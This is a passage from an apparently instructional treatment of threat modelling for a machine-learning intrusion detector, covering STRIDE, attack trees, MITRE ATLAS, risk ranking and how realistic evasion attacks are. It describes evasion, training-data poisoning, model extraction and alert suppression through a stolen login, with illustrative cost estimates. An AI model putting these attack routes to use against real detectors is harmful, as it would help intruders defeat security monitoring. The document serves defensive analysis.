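Other versions differ slightly. Janno Jaal and Hayretdin Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, and Alatwi add repudiation for data stores. This makes sense for a store that records who did what, because someone who wants to deny an action will try to delete the record. Alatwi also checks external entities for elevation of privilege. That seems unnecessary, since outsiders gain extra rights inside a process, where the team will look for this threat anyway.

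The invented detector has four external entities, seven processes and three data stores. With the categories from Hernan and colleagues, the team has

$$4 \times 2 + 7 \times 6 + 3 \times 3 = 59$$

combinations to check, and every arrow adds three more. For large systems, Jaal and Bahsi describe a shorter variant called *STRIDE-per-interaction*, which covers only the data flows that cross a trust boundary. The detector is small enough for the full version, *STRIDE-per-element*, which also checks the elements that attackers' data reaches after crossing the boundary.

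### STRIDE on two elements of the detector

The labelling software is a process, so all six categories apply to it:

| Category | Possible threat to the labelling software |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An intruder's program poses as the labelling software and writes its own labels to the flow store |
| Tampering | The data scientist changes the code so that all traffic from one machine counts as harmless |
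| Repudiation | An analyst submits a false verdict and later denies it, because the software doesn't record names |
| Information disclosure | An intruder reads the list of unflagged flows and learns which connections went unnoticed |
| Denial of service | Somebody crashes the software before the weekly retraining, so the newest flows have no labels |
| Elevation of privilege | A bug lets somebody at an analyst's workstation run code with the software's right to change the flow store |

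All of these belong on the list, and without the checklist the team might have missed a crash timed to spoil the retraining. However, the table omits the intruder who slowly trains the detector to accept large transfers. That intruder only exploits the automatic "harmless" labels, which are part of the company's own design, and STRIDE is much better at finding violations of a design than mistakes in it.

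For the traffic that travels from the company's machines to the sensor, which is a data flow, the team checks three categories:

- **Information disclosure.** Somebody who taps the connection can see which machines communicate with each other.
- **Denial of service.** An intruder sends so much traffic that the sensor starts to drop packets, and moves the stolen records while it can't keep up.
- **Tampering.** Somebody on the route alters other people's packets.

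Evasion is missing from this list, although it is the best-known attack on this kind of detector. Tampering seems the closest category, but it usually means changing data without permission, and intruders don't need permission to change their own traffic.

Experts classify evasion in different ways. Jaal and Bahsi treat it as tampering with the query sent to the model, which fits their healthcare system because the attacker alters a patient's data on its way to the model. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a supplement to Microsoft's general guidance, compares targeted evasion to remote elevation of privilege because the attacker gains control of the model. It compares random misclassification to a temporary denial of service, and makes the same comparison for a flood of false positives that overwhelms the people monitoring a system.

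Listing a threat matters more than choosing the right category for it. Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to "get too hung up over the terminology". But a team that knows only the six standard definitions might never think of evasion, so it should add evasion, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference to the checklist as reminders.

Marshall and colleagues also tell reviewers to assume that somebody has already compromised the training data, and to ask how the company would notice. Another of their questions is what it would take to make the model deny service to legitimate users. This is particularly important for the invented company because its detector blocks connections without waiting for an analyst.

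The team can examine a category in more detail with ready-made *threat trees*, which break down one kind of threat to one kind of element. Hernan and colleagues recommend a set from a Microsoft Press book and treat the lowest entries as questions. In their sales database example, one question led them to a threat they hadn't yet discussed. A salesperson could submit the same genuine file twice, appear to have sold more than a colleague, and win a trip to Hawaii. The detector's administration tool might have a similar problem. If an intruder recorded a genuine command that raised the alert threshold, they might be able to resend it after the lead analyst had lowered the threshold.

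### How attack trees work

The best-known description of attack trees is by Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, who uses the example of a burglar trying to open a safe. The burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place so that it opens easily later. Each of these methods may break down into smaller steps. A tree has four kinds of part:

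- **Root:** the attacker's goal, here opening the safe.
- **OR node:** a goal that the attacker can reach through any one of the branches below it. The root of this tree is an OR node because any of the four methods would open the safe.
- **AND node:** a goal that requires all the branches below it. To overhear the combination, the burglar has to listen to the owner's conversation and also get the owner to say the combination.
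- **Leaf:** an action that the team doesn't break down any further.

The team estimates a value for each leaf, such as its cost, and calculates the other values from the bottom up. An attacker needs only the cheapest branch of an OR node but has to pay for every branch of an AND node:

$$\text{cost(OR)} = \min(c_1, \dots, c_n) \qquad \text{cost(AND)} = c_1 + \dots + c_n$$

Schneier mostly uses dollars, but the tree can also hold other values, such as whether a step is possible or needs special equipment. The team can then look for the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. Time can be a better measure than money when attackers do the work themselves, according to O'Reilly's *An Alternative*.

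Probabilities are harder to use in an attack tree. Safety engineers combine the probabilities of separate failures in a similar diagram, the fault tree. This works best when the failures are independent. But attackers choose their next step, often in response to what just happened, so multiplying probabilities could give a misleading result.

### An attack tree for the detector

Suppose the criminal group from the adversary model has taken over one office laptop and wants to keep its traffic undetected. The tree below shows three ways to do this, with the group's effort measured in days. All the numbers are illustrative.

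- **Keep the compromised machine's traffic undetected** (root, OR): **7 days**
  - **Evade the classifier** (AND): **10 days**
    - Learn which features it uses: 3
    - Reshape the traffic: 2
    - Test the result: 5
  - **Poison the training data** (AND): **11 days**
    - Stay on the machine through a retraining: 7
    - Inject flows that will count as harmless: 4
  - **Suppress the alerts** (AND): **7 days**
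    - Steal an analyst's login: 6
    - Use it to raise the alert threshold: 1

In the notation above, the root's value is

$$\min(3+2+5,\; 7+4,\; 6+1) = \min(10, 11, 7) = 7$$

The easiest route is a conventional attack that requires no knowledge of machine learning. With a stolen login, the group can raise the threshold high enough to stop the detector from raising alerts or blocking connections, because the response software uses the same threshold for both. A team that spent its whole budget on making the classifier harder to fool would still be vulnerable to this attack.

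The numbers are invented, so this result doesn't show how often real attackers prefer stolen passwords. But Schneier reaches a similar conclusion about PGP, an email encryption program. People worried about the length of its keys, while an attacker could read the messages much more easily by recording what the victim typed. Marshall and colleagues also warn that neglecting traditional security helps attackers who target trained models.

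The team should check how much the answer depends on its estimates. Stealing a login would have to take over three days longer than estimated before another route took less work. That leaves some margin, but a guess about a criminal group's work could easily be wrong by more than that.

The estimate for testing may go out of date sooner. It assumes five days of a person's effort, enough for 100 tries at 20 a day. If software ran the tests unattended, they would still take five days but almost no effort. Evasion would then take the group about five days of effort and become the route requiring the least effort, unless the same software also made it easier to steal logins.

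The comparison also depends on whether the group wants to minimise effort or elapsed time. Staying on the machine through a retraining is mostly waiting. If the group injected its flows during the same week, poisoning would take 7 days from start to finish, the same as the conventional route. Adding the times at an AND node is correct for total effort, or for steps that have to follow one another. When steps can run in parallel, the elapsed time is that of the longest one. The team must therefore decide whether it means effort or elapsed time before it asks anybody for estimates.

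The values in the tree also depend on the attacker. The disloyal data scientist already knows the features and can test against a private copy of the model, so evasion might take only the two days of reshaping plus an hour or two of testing. Schneier advises combining the tree with knowledge of each attacker, including their money, skill, access and willingness to go to jail. The invented company therefore needs at least one set of values for the criminals and another for the insider.

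Finally, the tree may be missing a branch, such as attacks on neighbouring machines whose traffic never passes the sensor. Schneier accepts that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack, and recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend, repeating this over several months if necessary.

### The 46 threats in Alatwi and Morisset's model

Alatwi and Morisset used both tools on a typical intrusion detector with a trained model. Their 46 threats consist of 24 from STRIDE and 22 from an attack tree. The STRIDE threats divide up as follows:

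| Category | Number of threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 7 | Altering the detector's decisions |
| Spoofing | 5 | Posing as an authorised source to change the configuration |
| Information disclosure | 4 | Reading stored data |
| Denial of service | 4 | Flooding the system with requests |
| Repudiation | 2 | Switching off the logs |
| Elevation of privilege | 2 | Exploiting a software flaw to gain more rights |

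The root of the attack tree is compromising the detector, and its two main branches are attacks before and after the model goes into service. The first branch has six attacks: four kinds of poisoning and two kinds of backdoor. The second has 16: five kinds of evasion, two attacks that infer private information, and nine others, such as extracting or replacing the model.

The early work on this subject concentrated on evasion, so one of the model's strengths is its breadth. A team could use it to check whether it had forgotten log files or the possibility that somebody swaps the whole model. But the details need care, because the thesis describes some attacks in one way in the text and in another way in the table that assesses them:

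| Attack | Description in the text | Description in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Strict evasion | The attacker collects the detector's inputs and outputs and trains a substitute model on them | The attacker creates inputs "under strict constraints" |
| Non-adaptive evasion | The attacker trains a local model on data like the detector's training data | The attacker makes a single attempt without feedback |
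| Input manipulation | The attacker changes feature values in the training data | The attacker changes input data so that the model makes wrong predictions |

These differences affect what a defender should do. If strict evasion means training a substitute model, the attacker needs many examples of the detector's verdicts, and the company can watch for a machine that collects them. If it means working under tight constraints, watching for such a machine may be useless. The text describes input manipulation as poisoning, but the table places the resulting errors "during inference", which suggests evasion. If it were counted as evasion, it would belong in the other half of the tree, and the split would be 5 and 17.

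The total of 46 also includes some overlaps. Both tools produced an entry about flaws such as buffer overflows, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The tree lists supply-chain attacks and flaws in software dependencies separately, though both concern code from other suppliers. Another entry, "fuzzing" (sending a model random inputs to find weaknesses), is a way to prepare an attack rather than a harmful event. A team should therefore treat 46 as the number of entries to review, not as a measure of how dangerous these detectors are.

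The tree has a different weakness. Alatwi explains AND nodes carefully, but as she describes her own tree, its branches only divide attacks into types and subtypes. They don't show which steps an attacker has to combine, so nobody can use the tree to calculate the cost of an attack route. It works well as a classification, and Alatwi presents it as a generic starting point for more detailed trees, which the invented company would still have to build itself.

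Most of the STRIDE threats are just as general. "Adversary deletes data from the database" could apply to a payroll system. The thesis groups these threats by category rather than by element, so a reader can't tell whether the database holds flows, labels or something else. In the invented detector, deleting a day of harmless flows would hardly matter, but deleting the analysts' verdicts would remove the only labels a person has checked.

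### Joining conventional and adversarial attacks

STRIDE and attack trees each have a weakness that the other only partly makes up for. A team using STRIDE examines elements one at a time, so it can miss an attack made up of several steps that look minor on their own. Hernan and colleagues admit they can't prove that a system is safe from spoofing whenever all its components are. Attack trees show how steps combine, but someone has to think of the steps first. Jaal and Bahsi criticise trees for offering no way to model the system or to search it systematically.

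Using the two tools separately can also miss links between threats. Alatwi uses the tree for the learning algorithm and STRIDE for everything else, so a stolen password appears in the STRIDE list and evasion appears in the tree, but neither shows that the password might make the evasion possible.

Jaal and Bahsi try to solve this by searching for conventional and adversarial threats in a single pass of STRIDE. Their example is a healthcare system that collects readings such as heart rate and blood sugar from patients at home. A model then makes predictions that help doctors decide on treatment. Their data flow diagram covers the model's whole life cycle, from preparing the data to monitoring the finished model. For each element on the attack surface, they look for both kinds of threat in every STRIDE category that applies.

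The query that carries patient data to the model shows how this works:

- **Tampering** gives an adversarial threat: somebody alters the data slightly so that the model makes a wrong prediction.
- **Information disclosure** gives a conventional threat: somebody eavesdrops on the patient's data.
- **Denial of service** gives another conventional threat: somebody sends so many queries that doctors can't get predictions.

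Because all three concern the same arrow, it is easier to see how one leads to another. An eavesdropper who records enough queries and predictions can train a copy of the model, which Jaal and Bahsi call a "shadow model", and use it to prepare an evasion attack. Encrypting the connection would therefore protect the model as well as the patients' privacy. Jaal and Bahsi describe other such links. For example, an attacker might have to get around a limit on the number of queries before stealing a model through its outputs.

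They found 18 threats in the machine-learning part of the system, 8 adversarial and 10 conventional. Of the 18, 10 concerned data flows, 5 concerned processes and 3 concerned data stores. The total is lower than Alatwi's, but the two exercises cover different systems and count threats differently, so the totals don't show which method is better.

There is little evidence that the method works well. Jaal and Bahsi sent the results to four experts from their own professional networks. All four considered the threats relevant, but they named missing ones, including rogue employees and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi reply that these threats aren't specific to machine learning, but their method is meant to include conventional threats, and a backdoor can also be a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into a model. They concede that backdoors could target the model's development and that insider threats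 deserve another look.

The basic idea is still useful, and the invented company can apply it to its attack tree. So far, the tree keeps theft and evasion on separate branches. A criminal group could combine them by stealing a retired model, reshaping its traffic, and testing the result on the stolen copy. If the theft takes $t$ days, reshaping takes 2 and private testing takes 1 (illustrative figures), the combined route costs

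$$t + 2 + 1 = t + 3$$

days. It is cheaper than ordinary evasion if the theft takes less than 7 days, and cheaper than suppressing the alerts if it takes less than 4. The team can't put a value on $t$ until it finds out how well the company protects its old model files, which is a good reason to ask.

### Checking the list against MITRE ATLAS

The same attack name can mean different things in different papers. Alatwi uses "model reprogramming" for crafted queries that make a model do a task it wasn't built for. Jaal and Bahsi use it for altering a model so that it gives incorrect or biased outputs. A shared catalogue of attacks reduces this confusion and can show a team which threats it has missed.

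The main catalogue for attacks on AI systems is MITRE ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It sorts attacks into *tactics*, which are an attacker's immediate aims, and *techniques*, which are ways to achieve them. Its case studies show how attackers combine the techniques. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional attacks. When ATLAS launched in June 2021, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, according to MITRE ATLAS (2021).

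The catalogue has grown quickly. The figures for 2025 come from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) and from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security company's guide:

| Version of ATLAS | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

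Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that the research phase ending with the April 2026 updates contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. A team should therefore record which release it used, because a check done a year ago could have missed dozens of current entries.

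It is best to use the catalogue after STRIDE and the attack trees, so that people think about their own system first. The team then goes through the techniques and sorts each one into one of three groups:

- **Already on the list.** Crafting data that fools a model is the evasion branch of the detector's tree.
- **Not applicable.** Much of the recent growth concerns language models and AI agents. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text, doesn't apply to a classifier that receives only numbers. The team should record this reason, because the answer will change if the company adds a language model.
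- **Missing.** One technique is model extraction. An older version of the ATLAS text, which the threat-sharing project MISP keeps, explains that attackers can use the copied model to craft adversarial data. The detector's tree assumes that the criminals test their traffic on the real network, so the team should add this as an alternative.

An attacker with one laptop can make 140 tries a week, which is probably too few to produce a good copy of the model, but a group with 50 machines could make 7,000 (illustrative figures).

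ATLAS users can also filter techniques by maturity, meaning how much evidence there is that they work. A technique labelled "feasible", for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. The filter could help a team with little time decide where to begin, but a technique that only researchers have used could still work against the team's detector.

The cheapest route in the example, through an analyst's stolen login, is a conventional attack, so the team should check it against ATT&CK. According to the April entry in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), MITRE split the old tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Going by the names, both apply to the detector's tree, since reshaping traffic to look harmless is closest to stealth and raising the alert threshold impairs a defence. A team that looked only for stealthy traffic could miss somebody who changed the settings.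 ATT&CK is much larger than ATLAS. The October 2026 release has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, according to MITRE ATT&CK, so the team should concentrate on the parts that match its own diagram.

Some researchers would begin with a list of known attacks instead of using one as a final check. In *ADMIn*, Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss sort published attacks into those on data, models and inputs, and match them to the stages of software development. They argue that starting from assets is useful for developers and vendors but may not be best for organisations that only use the software. This argument applies well to a company that bought its detector and can't accurately diagram its internals.

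The invented company has less justification for starting from a catalogue because it built its own detector. A catalogue can remind the team that poisoning exists, but only someone who knows the labelling software can point out that it applies "harmless" labels automatically.

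## Ranking the threats: what is feasible and what matters

The team's list now includes the 46 threats in Alatwi and Morisset's general model, plus those from the company's own diagram and attack tree. At an illustrative half a working day each, those 46 alone would take the team 23 working days. The company could lose its customer records to some of these threats, while others would only take up an afternoon, so the order in which the team addresses them matters.

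Most ranking methods combine how likely a threat is with how much harm it would do. If the team can put numbers on both, the risk is the expected loss per year:

$$\text{risk} = p \times L$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the threat happens within a year, and $L$ is the loss if it does. Few companies have enough records to estimate $p$ well, so many teams rate both factors as low, medium or high.

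Alatwi similarly aims to work out each threat's risk level, and she explains that impact is generally rated low, medium or high. Her tables, however, contain descriptions instead of ratings. They give "total system compromise" as an impact of three of the STRIDE threats, so readers can't tell which of the three to worry about most. She also finds that not all the threats are relevant or pose high risks, but she doesn't list the ones a team could drop.

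A team can still use her reasoning after checking whether it applies to their system. For example, she calls evasion highly probable because it requires no access to training data. That argument would put evasion above poisoning for many detectors, but not for the invented one, because anybody who sends it traffic also contributes to its training data.

### DREAD and the bug bar

DREAD was an early attempt at Microsoft to turn such judgements into a score. The letters stand for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The version in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) gives each threat 0 to 10 points in each category and ranks threats by their total. For exploitability, an attack that requires advanced programming and networking skills gets 2.5 points, and one that requires only a web browser gets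 10.

Microsoft stopped using DREAD because the scores were unreliable. According to *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, different people gave the same bug different scores, especially in the middle of the scale, where nobody could define the difference between a 6 and a 7. That difference could matter because a team might fix only bugs that scored above 6.5.

Discoverability caused another problem. It could rise from 1 to 10 overnight if somebody published the flaw. If the overall score is the average of the five categories, that change alone adds

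$$\frac{10-1}{5} = 1.8$$

points, which would take a bug from 5.5 to 7.3 although the software hadn't changed. DREAD was also hard to apply to bugs that outsiders reported, so Microsoft ended up with two ranking systems that repeatedly disagreed.

Its replacement was the *bug bar*, a list of outcomes with a severity for each. Microsoft's criteria include, for example, permanently changing a user's data in a common or default scenario. People can agree on whether that has happened more easily than on whether something deserves a 6 or a 7. (The Wisconsin notes say that STRIDE superseded DREAD, which seems unlikely, since STRIDE sorts threats by kind and doesn't rank them.)

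The invented company would need its own bug bar. Microsoft rates a vulnerability in a security feature as "Important" by default, and the whole detector is a security feature, so almost everything on the team's list would start with the same rating. A more useful bar would distinguish an outsider who can stop all blocking from one who can get a single kind of traffic accepted.

### What risk matrices get wrong

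A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and each cell gives a risk level. Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which he calls *range compression*.

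If the serious hazards are also the rare ones, a matrix can be worse than guessing. Suppose a team measures likelihood $p$ from 0 to 1, and impact $s$ as a fraction of the worst loss it can imagine. It calls anything above 0.5 "high" and everything else "low". One high and one low make a medium risk, and two lows make a low risk. Now suppose that all the threats lie on the line $s = 0.75 - p$ (all figures are illustrative):

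| Threat | $p$ | $s$ | Rating in the matrix | $p \times s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and serious | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Moderate on both counts | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |

The team would deal with the rare threat first, although the other is more than twice as large. The ratings put every medium and low pair on this line in the wrong order, because $p(0.75-p)$ is largest in the middle, where both factors count as low. For these pairs, the ratings are less accurate than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

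*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls such a reversal *risk inversion*. An ordinal scale ranks values without measuring the distance between them, so "high" is more than "medium" by an unknown amount. The paper proposes RISKEE as an alternative, a tool under development that uses truly quantitative methods with attack trees.

Others think a team shouldn't quantify risk at all. *Zen and the art of not quantifying risk*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that the work of addressing a risk depends mainly on the change it requires, not on the size of the risk. This is a good reason to record how much work each fix takes next to the threat, and to make easy fixes without debating their rank. But a company that can't fix everything still has to choose what to fix, and rough numbers can help it see which assumptions that choice depends on.

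### Three threats and one changed assumption

The team rates three threats from its attack tree, all from the criminal group that has taken over one office laptop. Threats that take less effort are generally rated more likely, and in the tree stealing a login was the easiest route and poisoning the hardest. Slow training causes the largest loss because the detector keeps accepting the traffic even if the group moves to another machine. All figures are illustrative.

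| Threat | Likelihood per year | Loss | Expected loss | Expected loss if the group has a retired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group steals an analyst's login and raises the alert threshold | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The group slowly trains the detector to accept large transfers | 4% | $600,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| The group disguises its traffic to evade the classifier | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

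In the last column, the team assumes that somebody has stolen an old model file. The group can now practise in private, so evasion takes about three days of effort, and the team raises its likelihood from 5% to 20%. Evasion goes from last place to first. It overtakes the stolen login as soon as its likelihood passes 12.5%, so the team doesn't need a precise estimate to know that the old model files matter. (A stolen model might also help with slow training, but the table leaves this out.)

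A coarse matrix would not show this change. If "medium" likelihood meant 3% to 30% and "high" impact meant more than $100,000, all three threats would be in the same cell before and after the theft.

### What real traffic can do

The 5% for evasion is little more than a guess. Published evasion rates look more solid, but many come from experiments that an outsider could not repeat, because the researchers changed feature values directly (feature space) and an outsider can change only the traffic itself (problem space).

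A change in feature space therefore counts only if real traffic can produce it and the traffic still does its job. If $\phi$ is the software that turns traffic into features, an altered set of features $x'$ passes the test if there is some traffic $t'$ such that

$$\phi(t') = x' \quad \text{and} \quad t' \text{ still achieves the attacker's goal}$$

Suppose an attack algorithm finds that the detector would accept a flow with 100 packets and 60 bytes. If the byte count includes packet headers, no such flow can exist, because an IPv4 header alone takes at least 20 bytes, so 100 packets need at least 2,000. But if it includes only the content after the headers, the flow is possible, because some packets carry no content. The team can't apply the test without knowing exactly how its software calculates each feature.

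Features also depend on each other. An attacker who adds bytes to a flow without adding packets also raises the average packet size, whether or not that helps. Adding is usually easier than removing, since a sender can pad or delay packets but can't send a file in fewer bytes than its compressed size.

Whether the traffic still achieves the group's goal can depend on how large a transfer the detector accepts. Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that the group wants to copy 20 gigabytes of customer records and the detector accepts transfers below 50 megabytes. The group needs 400 transfers, which take 20 days at 20 a day and fit its plan of several weeks. If the detector accepted only transfers below 1 megabyte, the group would need 20,000 transfers and almost three years. It could produce the traffic in both cases, but in the second it would probably give up.

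The feasibility test also depends on the adversary. It doesn't rule out threats from the disloyal data scientist, who can change features directly. When the team dismisses a threat as infeasible, it should record which adversary it had in mind.

### Alatwi's experiment on realism

Alatwi examined how well common evasion methods keep to the limits of network data. Most researchers who had used these methods on detectors hadn't checked this, even though the methods came mainly from work on images, where an attacker can change each pixel independently.

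She trained a neural network with three hidden layers on each of two public datasets. WSN-DS has 374,661 records from a wireless sensor network, of which about 9% are attacks. The version of BoT-IoT she used has about 3.6 million records from a network of internet-connected devices, and 99% of the records are attacks. She then ran ten evasion methods from a standard software library with their default settings. She ran most of them in both a targeted version, meant to cause a particular wrong answer, and an untargeted version, meant to cause any wrong answer.

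Her *evasion rate* is the percentage of attack records that the network classified as harmless. To measure realism, she averaged three percentages into an *unrealism index*:

$$U = \frac{P + R + C}{3}$$

$P$ is the average percentage of features that the method changed, and $R$ is the percentage of records with a value outside the permitted range. $C$ is the percentage of records with an impossible category. In WSN-DS, that means a yes-or-no feature with a value other than 0 or 1. In BoT-IoT, it means a record that belongs to several network protocols at once.

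The table shows five of the targeted attacks:

| Method | Evasion rate, WSN-DS | Evasion rate, BoT-IoT | Average unrealism index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original attack records) | 2% | 0.06% | 0 |
| Elastic Net | 85% | 62% | 31 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 85% | 45% | 95 |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 23% | 44 |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 13% | 4% | 100 |
| Zeroth Order Optimization | 1% | 0.01% | 0.7 |

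Some of the altered records contain absurd values. WSN-DS has a feature called "Rank" whose original values range from 0 to 99 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1. The Basic Iterative Method produced rescaled values as low as −0.3, which would be a rank of about −30.

Alatwi concludes that the most effective attacks were also the most unrealistic, and that none kept to all the constraints. Her results support the conclusion about constraints better than the one about effectiveness. Elastic Net had the highest average evasion rate, 73%, but scored only 31 on the index. The Fast Gradient Sign Method got the most unrealistic score possible and almost never succeeded.

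Elastic Net deserves a closer look because some of its successes might be possible in practice. On WSN-DS, none of its records had a value out of range, and 42.6% had an impossible yes-or-no value. Since 85.0% evaded the network, at least

$$85.0\% - 42.6\% = 42.4\%$$

of the attack records evaded it and passed both checks. On BoT-IoT, the same calculation gives at least 18%. For HopSkipJump on WSN-DS, by contrast, 98% of the records had an impossible value, so at most 2% could have passed.

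Even the 42.4% may not correspond to any real traffic. Alatwi's checks don't cover relations between features, such as bytes and packets, and she didn't build packets from the altered records or test whether the attacks still worked. She also counts Elastic Net as a black-box method, but it normally needs access to the model's internals to calculate its changes.

The index can also be too strict. A realistic attack may alter many features at once. For example, an intruder who pads a transfer with junk changes the number of bytes, the average packet size and perhaps the duration. Some values outside the training range are possible, such as an unusually long connection, while others, such as a negative duration, are always impossible.

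For the invented company, results like these show that a model is sensitive, which belongs in the list of vulnerabilities, but they don't show how likely evasion is. An 85% evasion rate in feature space could mean 85%, 42% or 0% on a real network, depending on how many of the altered records an attacker could turn into working traffic.

### Attacks without gradients

Many of the strongest attack methods in research rely on *gradients*, which show how a small change to each feature would affect the model's score. An attacker normally needs a copy of the model to calculate them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks as impractical against real detectors because attackers don't have the model, outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it, and its features constrain each other. The paper describes simple "blind" changes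 as more practical because they require no knowledge of the model and no feedback.

The point about queries applies less to the invented detector, which reveals its verdict whenever it blocks a connection. The point about gradients holds only while no model file has leaked. Both are reasons to divide "evasion" into separate threats. Of the 5% likelihood in the ranking, the team might assign three percentage points to blind changes, nearly two to probing, and the small remainder to gradient attacks (illustrative figures). If the model were stolen, the share for gradient attacks would grow most.

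Retraining may also hinder an attacker, because an input that fools this week's model may not fool next week's. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems, Especially Dynamic Ones* (2023) criticises earlier assessments for ignoring the dynamic nature of modern models. This protection is weak for the invented detector, because consecutive versions share most of their training data and the automatic labels favour the intruder.

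An attacker may not need gradients to search for a weakness either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a detector of malicious files with an attack that uses gradients to choose promising changes and then tries many of them. More trials per step made the attack more effective, but the gains eventually became small. The paper suggests that an attacker without gradients could pick changes at random and keep the best. That would probably take more trials, which is a minor problem on a private copy but a major one on a network where the criminal group risks only 20 a day.

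Poisoning can pass the feasibility test more easily than evasion. The junk traffic in Huang and colleagues' experiments passes because anyone who can send traffic can send more of it. For the invented detector, the harder part is keeping the intruder's flows unflagged. The team should rate poisoning by how many unflagged flows an intruder could add, rather than by whether the intruder could open the training database.

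### What attackers have done in practice

Field evidence can show whether attackers use the methods that researchers study. In the best-known attempt to collect it, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

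They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company's commercial phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. NIST's figure of 4,600 may cover only part of these. The vast majority of the phishing pages they analysed were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset of the rest used the cropping, masking and blurring that NIST describes, which are decades-old tricks.

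Even this evidence requires interpretation. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reuses 100 of the pages and explains that two researchers had looked at them and inferred the attackers' strategies. Only the attackers could confirm their intent, since a blurred logo might be an attempt to fool a classifier or just a badly copied picture.

A model is often only one of several obstacles to an attacker. Facebook's spam detection, another of the 2023 paper's cases, combines machine learning with other techniques in layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The final decision depends on several layers and doesn't come instantly, so a spammer can't easily learn why a message was caught. Testing the bottom model alone would overestimate the spammer's chances.

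The paper also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise. A ranking by queries alone would leave out the time people spend thinking, which may be the larger part of the effort. At 20 tries a day, the criminal group would need 16 days for 320 queries and about a month for 608, so evasion would be feasible either way.

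Research papers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, published at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found three that gave a cost in dollars, and none that included human effort. They want threat modelling to be based on costs, because a real attacker will choose the cheapest way to reach a goal.

Catalogues of "real-world" attacks need similar care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS and sorts them by what would limit the risk. In some, the attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to attack it. Such cases can prove that an attack is possible, but a team shouldn't use their number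 to estimate how often criminals attempt it.

Security teams have given attacks on trained models a low priority. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the simple tactics that real attackers use. The earlier paper by Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues cites an industry study in which organisations held back because no defence was truly effective in practice. Attackers' preference for simple tactics is a good reason to rank a threat low, but the lack of an effective defence isn't. Being unable to prevent an attack affects how the invented company should respond to it but doesn't make the attack less likely.

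### Attacks that leave no record

The field evidence can't include perfect evasions, because nobody reports them. The phishing study could find only pages that had made the detector uncertain, and the incident database contains only what somebody noticed. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues keep their claims within these limits. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

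How much weight the missing reports deserve depends on how likely it is that an attack would stay hidden. Let $q$ be the probability that no report would exist even if attackers were using gradients. If they weren't, there would certainly be no report. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after the search} = \text{odds before the search} \times q$$

Suppose somebody starts at even odds. If $q$ is 0.9, because such attacks almost never come to light, the probability that attackers use gradients falls only from 50% to 47%. If $q$ is 0.2, it falls to 17%. (These are illustrative figures.)

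The right value is probably different for whether an intrusion happened and for how it was done. Stolen customer records may turn up for sale, and investigators can then search stored traffic for the theft. They would find it much harder to tell whether the intruder had calculated the shape of the traffic, guessed it, or been lucky. The lack of reports is therefore moderate evidence that evasion rarely causes large losses, but weak evidence about how intruders do it. Slow poisoning may be even harder to recognise, because the resulting errors look like a model's ordinary mistakes.

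The objection doesn't justify putting gradient attacks at the top of the list either. An undetected attack could just as well have used a stolen password, a blind change to the traffic or a gap in the sensor's coverage, and each of these takes less effort than reconstructing the model. The team should rank the simple routes first but give the sophisticated ones a wide probability range, such as 0.1% to 5% a year, instead of zero.

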